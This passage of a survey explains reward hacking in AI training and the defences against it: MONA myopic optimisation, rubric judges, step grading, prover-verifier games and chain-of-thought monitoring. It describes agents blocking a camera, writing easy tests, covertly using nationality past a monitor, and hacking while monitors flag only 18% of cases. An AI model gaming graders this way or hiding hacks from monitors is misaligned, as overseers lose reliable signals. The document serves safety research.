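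The set-up makes this result less general than it looks. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried.

The result also depends on how the grader treated easy tests. Filan asked why the MONA-trained model did not learn to write easy tests, since they were correct and the simplest to write. Lindner replied that the grader probably mildly favoured varied tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not try a grader that rewards correctness alone. With such a grader, he said, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones, and only the model's initial habits would keep the model from writing easy ones. He considers a grader that slightly disfavours ten identical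 tests a fair stand-in for a human. MONA's overseer therefore has to rate the first step of a hack below the honest alternative, even if it does not recognise the hack.

The loan task represents a rule that an agent can break while appearing to follow it. The agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. It earns 1 if the decision matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers constructed the data so that whether income exceeds expenses predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

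0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

In five runs with each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, which should be impossible without using nationality. The monitor did not reveal the difference, because its penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed, so nationality affected only the ordinary agents' decisions.

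A designer could have suspected the ordinary agents because they scored above 0.4, the most an honest agent can score. In real tasks, this limit is seldom known. The counterfactual check does not need it, but the designer has to know which piece of information the agent should ignore.

Camera Dropbox, the simulated grid, allowed longer episodes. The grid is four by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent earns 1 for every box, minus 0.01 per step. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both boxes in the hole.

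To construct the approval, the researchers first trained a well-behaved agent on a corrected reward, which is positive for the first box and negative for any further one. They then calculated how valuable each position was for that agent. Blocking the camera does not help that agent, so the approval does not reward blocking. A designer could not build approval like this in practice, because it requires the correct reward. With this approval, an agent optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box as intended, while an agent optimised over the full 50 steps blocked the camera.

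Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never happened to try the hack. They started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. They show the best of three runs and report that the others were similar.

Another experiment used a series of auctions in which two agents could profit by agreeing to keep prices low. Ordinary RL agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

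### The horizon as a dial

A designer can choose any horizon from one step to the whole episode. The M-step version of MONA credits each action with the instantaneous rewards from that step and the next M − 1, plus the overseer's approval at the end of those M steps. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary RL.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, is a more familiar way to shorten the horizon. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward 20 steps later still counts for 12% of its value, so a large enough payoff can make preparing a hack worthwhile. With M = 5, training gives an action no direct credit for a reward that far ahead.

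A reward beyond the horizon can still affect an action indirectly. Actions close to the later reward receive credit for it, which changes what the agent does at that point. That changes the expected rewards for earlier actions within their own horizons. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than that of direct optimisation but hard to predict.

In Camera Dropbox, the agent began to block the camera once its horizon was long enough to cover the steps between blocking it and collecting the extra reward. The number of steps depended on the starting position. Another version had four semi-transparent boxes, and blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without causing it. A designer rarely knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, and so has to choose a short horizon to be safe.

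The researchers added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer who makes mistakes. When the approval was very noisy and the horizon short, the agent often failed at the task. A longer horizon compensated for the noise because the agent could learn more from the actual rewards. Noise raised the shortest horizon that gave good work but hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began, so the safe range narrowed but did not disappear. Lindner gave about 5 to 15 steps as an example of a safe range, and said the small effect of noise had surprised him.

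Without the approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

Random noise is a mild test, as Lindner acknowledged. People's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and an overseer who consistently likes the first step of some hack could teach the agent that hack even with a one-step horizon.

A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two paths without any approval. Lindner recalled the rewards roughly as follows:

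| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after 1 | Total after 2 | Total after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

With a one-step horizon, the agent takes the upper path and ends up with 91. With two steps, it takes the lower path and ends up with −91. With three, it takes the upper path again. Only optimisation over the full episode is certain to find the highest total.

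A horizon of M steps is not generally guaranteed to prevent hacks longer than M steps, because the preparation for a long hack may happen to earn reward in the short term. The agent then prepares the hack by accident and may end up close enough to the final reward to complete it deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for long hacks, because outcomes that look good but are bad are hard to reach without planning. Lindner told Filan that proving a guarantee would require assumptions about how hard it is to stumble into such hacks, and that the researchers found no set of assumptions they were happy with.

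### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. If the approval reflects what actually happens after the action, it passes later rewards back to that action, as ordinary RL does. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could make use of |
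| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may make an action look more useful than it is |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee the payoff of a hack and not mention the hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
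| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Most hacks return, except those that rely on something the simulator lacks |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the actual rewards | The method is now ordinary RL |

They expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. The overseer can then approve a step that they could not follow up themselves, as long as they understand why it helps. The experiments with language models used this kind of approval. The overseer can put a lot of effort into each prediction, because predictions are needed only in training. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer judges it, although this gives it another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

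More knowledge can make approval less safe, for example when the overseer relies on a prediction market whose traders earn money by correctly forecasting the agent's final reward. If some traders notice that an action sets up a hack, they will bet on a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without learning why the forecast is high.

The researchers tested outcome-based approval on the loan task. They gave the agent's rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Because the copy was frozen, the agent could not coordinate with its own later self. Hacking still came back, because the agent learned to influence the frozen model's decisions, as shown by the results changing again when only the nationality was changed.

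Most designers would have to train a model to supply the approval, because people cannot judge every step of a long training run. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this after checking the original result. In the original released data, ordinary RL ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from that data instead of repeating the training, so they confirm what the original runs produced but are not an independent replication.

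The learned approver used two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour from the time step, the position and the action, and the other estimated the probability of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases.

This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. Training a classifier to predict hacks also requires examples that somebody has identified as hacks, so the experiment with this approver does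 not test whether MONA can prevent hacks that nobody recognises, which is its main promise.

### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-driven development task, an agent can write thorough tests and then submit a program that lists every test input with its expected output. Lindner said this sometimes happened under both methods, and that the penalty for long programs was meant to prevent it. Another example is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, since a single flattering answer can earn a high rating.

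Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. Over many steps, an agent can lead the overseer into situations people do not understand, or interfere with evidence the overseer will rely on later. This is a pragmatic argument, and it holds only if the steps are small enough to judge. If a single step lets the agent work alone for a day, that step can hide everything that would otherwise have been a multi-step hack. Lindner suggests, for example, letting an agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach is good, instead of waiting a day to grade the final result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that the designer could not recover from.

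MONA also rewards each step for using whatever earlier steps produce. If a rewritten loan application happened to reveal nationality, training would still reward the agent for using nationality in the decision. Lindner thinks this might happen in the loan task with stronger training.

### Hacks in the overseer's forecast

Richard Ngo made the best-known case against this kind of training in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. One of his arguments is that judging an action by its predicted results can bring back the incentives that the short horizon removes, because the overseer may be fooled by the predicted results just as they would be by real ones. In Filan's retelling, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well, and approves, without realising that it will be pro-AI propaganda. The approval rewards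 the first step of a long hack, even though the training horizon is only one step.

Lindner accepts that a policy of this kind could score well under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training adjusts the policy gradually, and the early steps of a hack usually look strange for the task, so the overseer will rate them below an ordinary good step. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic case in which every small step toward the hack wins approval. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer predicts that they will approve of the chemical after taking it, so they approve of it now, which encourages the system to make slightly stronger versions. Lindner had no argument that MONA would prevent this. He described it as a case where the later reward leaks into the approval.

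The two largely agreed that MONA fails in this way when the overseer correctly predicts a good result but not the bad means of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who sees how the agent will get the payoff will disapprove. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is rare outside cases like prediction markets. Filan suggested that it might arise when an agent hands a task to another optimiser, such as a company or a program, because the overseer can tell that the optimiser will meet its target but not how. This seems a serious problem for agents that delegate much of their work, because banning delegation would limit what they can do and, as Filan notes, it is often hard to say what counts as creating an optimiser.

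Ngo also warned that a model trained with a short horizon may still learn to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and compare this to language models that learn to write coherent paragraphs although they are trained only to predict the next piece of text. MONA depends on training never rewarding plans that the overseer would not approve, rather than on the agent being unable to plan. Withholding that reward offers little protection if the model already has a goal of its own.

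MONA also has a practical drawback, because the overseer has to predict results that could simply be observed in ordinary training. If the coding agent restructures a program to make later changes easier, ordinary RL can reward it once those changes succeed, but MONA's overseer must judge the restructuring immediately. Lindner expects that collecting this approval will probably cost more than MONA saves in computation. Faster learning may offset part of that cost, since in some experiments MONA agents found good first steps early and then explored from there.

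### Judging with foresight or hindsight

Liang and others (2025) propose nearly the opposite of MONA. They want to stop chatbots from learning to please users, which happens when people rate an answer before they know how well it works. Their method shows the overseer a simulation of the answer's consequences before asking for a rating. This can expose advice that sounds convincing but turns out badly, which an overseer relying on foresight alone may miss.

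Farquhar and colleagues object that a rating given in hindsight depends on outcomes. They cite the loan experiment with the frozen model, where hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes. At least for systems more capable than people, they prefer to judge actions in advance and use better oversight against single-step hacks.

Whether it is better to judge an agent's action before or after seeing its outcome seems to depend on whether the agent can influence the evidence about that outcome. Suppose a coding agent recommends a software library. An overseer who judges the recommendation immediately can judge only the agent's argument, and the agent may argue well for a poor library. An overseer who waits also learns whether the finished program works. But if the agent wrote the tests for that program, waiting for the results rewards the agent for writing easy tests.

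The loan experiment favours foresight partly because of its design. The hack takes two steps, and the task includes no persuasive but bad advice that hindsight would expose. A fairer comparison would use a held-out evaluation and a task that allows both kinds of hack.

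## Stronger graders and work that graders can check

KL limits, quantilisation and short horizons restrict the agent so that it exploits fewer of the grader's mistakes, but they don't correct those mistakes. A designer can instead improve the grader. More preference data of the same kind helps only slowly, as the logarithmic bound on reward models implies ("Limiting how hard the agent is optimised against the reward"). Developers have therefore tried more capable judges, grades for each step of the work, and training that makes the work itself easier to check. These methods require more computing or expert labour, or reduce accuracy, and none of them removes reward hacking completely.

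### A better judge for the same rubric

Many tasks, such as answering a medical question, have no test suite. Developers often write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria marked as met / weight of all the criteria.

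Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but cost substantially more to run. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses. The panel had no part in training and used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from the judge and not the rubric.

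Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| The same, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
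| The same, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts.

Both judges are less safe than their agreement rates suggest. If a judge credits 30 of every 100 criteria and five of those credits are wrong, it has wrongly credited only 5% of the criteria, but one in six of the credits that training reinforces is false. A designer should therefore choose a judge by the share of its credits that are wrong rather than by its overall agreement with experts.

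Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical runs on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The run with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The run with the strong judge was still improving when it ended at 0.316. Stopping the weak run at its peak would have recovered much of the difference, but the peak could not be identified from that run's own reward.

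An analysis of 53,447 wrongly awarded credits found three common mistakes. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related claim, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a held-out judge from another model family may well make some of the same kinds of mistakes. Splitting compound criteria into single ones before training is easy and might reduce the largest group of mistakes.

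Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal of when to stop. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions. Then they compared how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric.

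The gap is normally negative. It rises toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. The gap is a promising signal for when to stop training early, although each setting had only one training run. It also depends on what the policy does when it sees the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal anything that the rubric omits.

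### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward bad work. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

Ratings on seven-point scales suggest a reason, since training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell more with the weak judge than with the strong one, by 2.26 points versus 0.95 on medical prompts and 1.65 versus 0.31 on science prompts. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

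About 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to criteria that a response meets by including some fact, disclaimer or piece of formatting. Under 9% goes to criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, but the mechanism is plausible, because it is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts that belong in an answer than to list all the ways the answer could mislead.

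The comparison without a rubric has weaknesses too. The same three models gave both verdicts, and the evidence that they match human experts covers only single criteria, not overall preferences. Conciseness also fell much more than the other qualities, so a bias against long answers may explain part of the result, though it would not easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

HealthBench would have misled a designer here. Its score rose throughout the run with the strong judge, but HealthBench is also a rubric, and it gives about three quarters of its weight to what a response includes. A held-out evaluation for an agent trained on rubrics should therefore include a judge that sees no rubric.

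Two later methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. Its tests also track the reward on the full rubric, to check that the method is not just slowing training down. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Dropping criteria cannot add a missing penalty, so the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found seem to need repair.

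### Grading steps instead of results

Outcome supervision grades only the result, while process supervision grades each step. Process supervision can therefore penalise an agent that reaches the right answer in the wrong way, which outcome supervision cannot do.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One problem asked how many face masks a character uses every two days. A model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

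"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" measured how often models gave wrong final answers and how often their correct answers rested on at least one wrong step. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model that imitated human solutions step by step. Among the correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's contained a wrong step, though these two figures are rough because the human raters disagreed a good deal. When a reward model helped to choose among 96 solutions, those shares fell to 12.4% and about 4%. Final-answer accuracy was nearly the same for the two kinds of training, and the difference appeared only when people read the reasoning.

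*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a model learned to predict the marks. The model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question, the step grader reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two graders had different training data, but the step grader also did better in a smaller experiment with identical data.

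Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax, meaning that process supervision, the safer method, also improved true performance in that setting. However, they used the grader only to choose among solutions from a fixed model and never trained a model to score well with it. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions gives a distribution about 6.5 nats from the model's own in KL divergence. The result therefore shows that choosing by step grades yields better solutions, but it doesn't show that a step grader withstands a policy trained to exploit it.

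More recent work treats that weakness as established. *VeriGate* (2026) cites studies in which policies trained directly on step graders exploited the graders' flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection to learned graders and replaces them with a program that checks, for example, whether a step's output has the declared type. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step grades still focuses on formal reasoning because logic can settle whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* extends the approach to questions that a model answers by looking up documents, where the grader must also check that the documents support each step.

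Grading each step does not by itself prevent agents from multi-step hacking, because ordinary RL still credits each step with the grades that follow it. The grades themselves may also depend on later events. Human labels are slow to collect, so developers often have a model finish the task many times from a given step and use the fraction of successful attempts as the step's label. For example, if a coding agent writes its own tests, 5 of 10 attempts might pass after it writes thorough tests and 9 of 10 after it writes easy ones. The labels would then be 0.5 and 0.9, and a grader trained on them would learn to grade writing easy tests as the better step.

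In agent tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that step graders for agents have to estimate correctness from eventual outcomes. Some methods deliberately include the final result, such as *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), which adds a discounted reward for the correct final answer to each step's grade. This makes sense in mathematics, where the answer key is sound, but not when the agent can hack the final reward.

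Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their methods by treating every step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, a grader trained on human labels chose one, and the model continued from there. They argue that grading actions individually removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback. An assistant that gradually makes its users easier to please would earn higher ratings later, but those ratings would not reinforce the actions that changed the users. They could not test this argument because their experiments used mathematics problems, which gave the model nothing to tamper with. MONA uses the same idea but adds a forecast of each action's usefulness, and its experiments included settings where hacking was possible.

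Step grades also require people who understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A program can score a layout on power use and area, but grading each design decision would take detailed knowledge of chip design.

### The legibility tax

A developer can train the agent to produce work that a weak grader can check, instead of improving the grader. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed what happens without such training. They used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

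Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The ideal outcome has two properties:

completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them

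soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover can produce.

In each round of training, a new verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from all earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier. If the verifier scores a solution above average, the prover's reward is that score when the solution's correctness fits the prover's role, and the negative of that score when it doesn't. Any other solution gets a reward of −1.

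Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover was much better at mathematics. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

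The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. This difference is called the legibility tax, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports it as 60% accuracy compared with 80%. Because the answer key was sound, the 20-point drop is a real loss, with no reduction in hacking to offset it. The benefit would have to come on tasks that have no answer key, where a reviewer must read the work. But training with the game requires an answer key, and Kirchner and colleagues only suggest that legibility might carry over to tasks without one.

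The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poor tuning may explain these failures. The verifier may also have been too weak to check the work, or so similar to the prover that the prover could easily predict its mistakes.

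Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training a second model to turn the first one's working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for a small verifier and is penalized if it changes the final answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator must still keep the answer, but it loses reward for being convincing. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, tries to argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee prove that at any equilibrium of this game, the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is both complete and sound. The proof applies only if the models reach an equilibrium.

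| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Adding the translator lost about one correct answer in 1,024 problems. A loss that small is close to inevitable, because the translator's reward requires it to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. It is much less certain that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and report only that the text generally became shorter and more structured. The 22.3% figure may also overstate the ordinary game's loss because, as they acknowledge, the prover in that comparison could not reason before writing its solution.

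A clear translation can help a reviewer decide whether an answer is right, but it may not show how the solver found that answer. If a coding agent copied a published fix, a translator could still write an honest and convincing argument that the fix works. A designer who wants to know whether the agent found the fix itself needs to see its actions or its original reasoning.

### Reading the reasoning without grading it

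Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to special-case the tests. If developers subtract reward whenever this monitor flags something, training reinforces any attempt that gets past it, including a hack that never appears in the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) cite several studies in which this kind of training made the reasoning less informative. For this reason, developers try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues likewise preferred a separate translator partly because training the reasoning to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

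The monitorability tax is the performance a developer gives up to keep an agent's reasoning informative. A developer who doesn't grade the reasoning cannot use it to penalise hacks that are invisible in the output, and may have to accept more hacking during training to be able to detect it. A monitor that reads the reasoning then works like a held-out evaluation, and it likewise loses its independence if its verdicts start to influence the agent's training.

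Keeping graders away from the reasoning may still not be enough. Yan and Hewitt trained models on rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the task. They used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, and three tasks:

| Task | Instruction | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Pays for exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two answers that people liked equally | Pays for favouring the one from Gemini over the one from Claude |
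| Coding | Write a correct program | Pays for passing some of the ten tests but not all |

For every model and task, they trained one copy on the flawed reward and a control copy on a correct one, each with three random seeds. Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor could not detect hacking just by spotting a suspicious hint in the input. The average hack rate was 0.87 with the flawed reward and 0.05 in the controls. A monitor based on gpt-5.6-luna, which read the prompt, the intended task and the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the attempts that contained a hack.

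The models mostly reasoned about the instruction while their outputs followed the reward. On the length task, some reasoned about how to stay within the word limit, then wrote three times as many words as it allowed. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A better monitor helps only if the reasoning contains evidence of the hack. A weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, did only slightly worse overall, and on the judging task the stronger one caught no more hacks because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

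When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor still missed most of the overlong answers from two of the three models, so the result did not depend on the answers contradicting an instruction. The monitor caught more of the third model's overlong answers because that model's reasoning listed many topics to cover, which suggested that a long answer would follow.

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning more informative without telling anyone what the hack was. After the first training run, another language model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and wrote eight possible descriptions of what was being rewarded. They kept the description that most increased the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They trained the model again from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They removed the description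 when updating the model, so that the model learned to mention the reward in its reasoning even with an ordinary prompt.

The monitor now flagged 85% of hacking attempts instead of 18%. Reasoning on the coding task included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Two scores that also count false alarms improved less. The score for detecting hacks rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for detecting that a model had trained on the flawed reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. On the judging task, the monitor began to flag honest control models, whose reasoning now mentioned aiming for a tie regardless of the quality of the answers.

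The hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, mostly because of one model on one task. The method makes hacking easier to see, but it does not make the agent much better and requires a second training run. The description may be the more useful product. According to one description for the coding task, the reward favoured "solutions that would fail at least one valid test", and a designer who read that could repair the reward before training again.

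These rewards were unusually easy to describe, however, because almost every high score came from the unwanted behaviour. The flawed coding reward gave no credit for a correct program, whereas a real test suite with gaps rewards both correct programs and hacks. If hacks made up only a small share of the high-scoring attempts, a description chosen for how much it raises the reward might well describe the honest behaviour and omit the hack.

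## Whether the trade-off grows with capability

Researchers have tested most of these methods on models much smaller than the ones developers deploy. A designer who relies on the results assumes that a more capable agent would behave similarly. But it might hack more, and preventing the hacks might reduce measured performance by more or less than it does for a small model.

"More capable" can mean four things. Model capability is what the model can do before it trains on the reward in question, and researchers usually estimate it from the model's size or a benchmark score. Task length is how much work the agent does before anyone grades it. The amount of optimisation is how long and how hard training or search pushes the reward up. The distance between agent and supervisor is how much of the agent's work the supervisor cannot judge. The four tend to grow together, because a developer with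 a larger model usually trains it for longer and gives it bigger tasks, while the human reviewers stay the same.

The gap between measured and true performance can also grow without the true cost of closing it growing. These scores are invented:

| | Ordinary RL, measured | Ordinary RL, true | Robust method, true | Gap under ordinary RL | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
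| Large model that finds more hacks | 95 | 50 | 72 | 45 | −22 |
| Large model that finds better, unfamiliar solutions | 95 | 90 | 75 | 5 | 15 |

If a larger model mainly finds more hacks, the gap grows and the robust method becomes more worthwhile. The gap shrinks if the model mainly finds good solutions that the robust method rules out, and using the method then reduces true performance more. Evidence that capable agents hack more is therefore a reason to expect robust methods to reduce true performance less as models improve, provided the methods still work. Nearly all the studies below measure hacking or the gap under ordinary training, and only one allows even a rough estimate of the loss in true performance at several model sizes.

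### The argument for growth

A flawed reward gives the same high score to many different behaviours. The Proxy Compression Hypothesis, Wang and colleagues' explanation of reward hacking, builds on this. A poor grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. A more capable agent can produce more of these behaviours, including hacks that need knowledge of the test software or several coordinated steps.

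A more capable agent's hacks are also harder to notice. Developers fix the exploits they see, so the remaining ones are those reviewers missed, and reviewers miss more when the work is longer and less familiar. More of the agent's best ideas also resemble AlphaGo's move 37, which expert commentators first thought was a mistake. A method that keeps the agent close to its starting policy, or to actions an overseer would approve, therefore rules out more good actions. In the worst case, as the agent becomes more capable, the designer loses more both by restricting it and by leaving it unrestricted.

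The weak point in this argument is the assumption that hacks will continue to take less effort than honest work. Greater capability makes honest work easier too, and an agent that can repair a fault in a minute gains little by searching for a published fix. Early evidence from Gao and colleagues did not favour either side, since their larger policy overoptimised at nearly the same point as the smaller one.

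### Larger models

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of the question. They trained neural networks from scratch in four simulations (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine deliberately flawed rewards, and varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

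In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed by letting motorway traffic flow faster, but the stopped cars made no progress. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this behaviour in the trend.

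The pandemic simulation is harder to classify. Its reward covered health and the economy but ignored political backlash. Larger networks tightened restrictions before infections became visible, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. True reward fell because it included the backlash against restrictions that the public could see no reason for. A designer who cared only about health and the economy would consider the same behaviour an excellent strategy, though few overseers would have approved it. Depending on what the designer really wants, the behaviour adds either to the gap between measured and true reward or to the true performance that a robust method gives up.

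The trade-off did not always grow with capability. One Atari experiment rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

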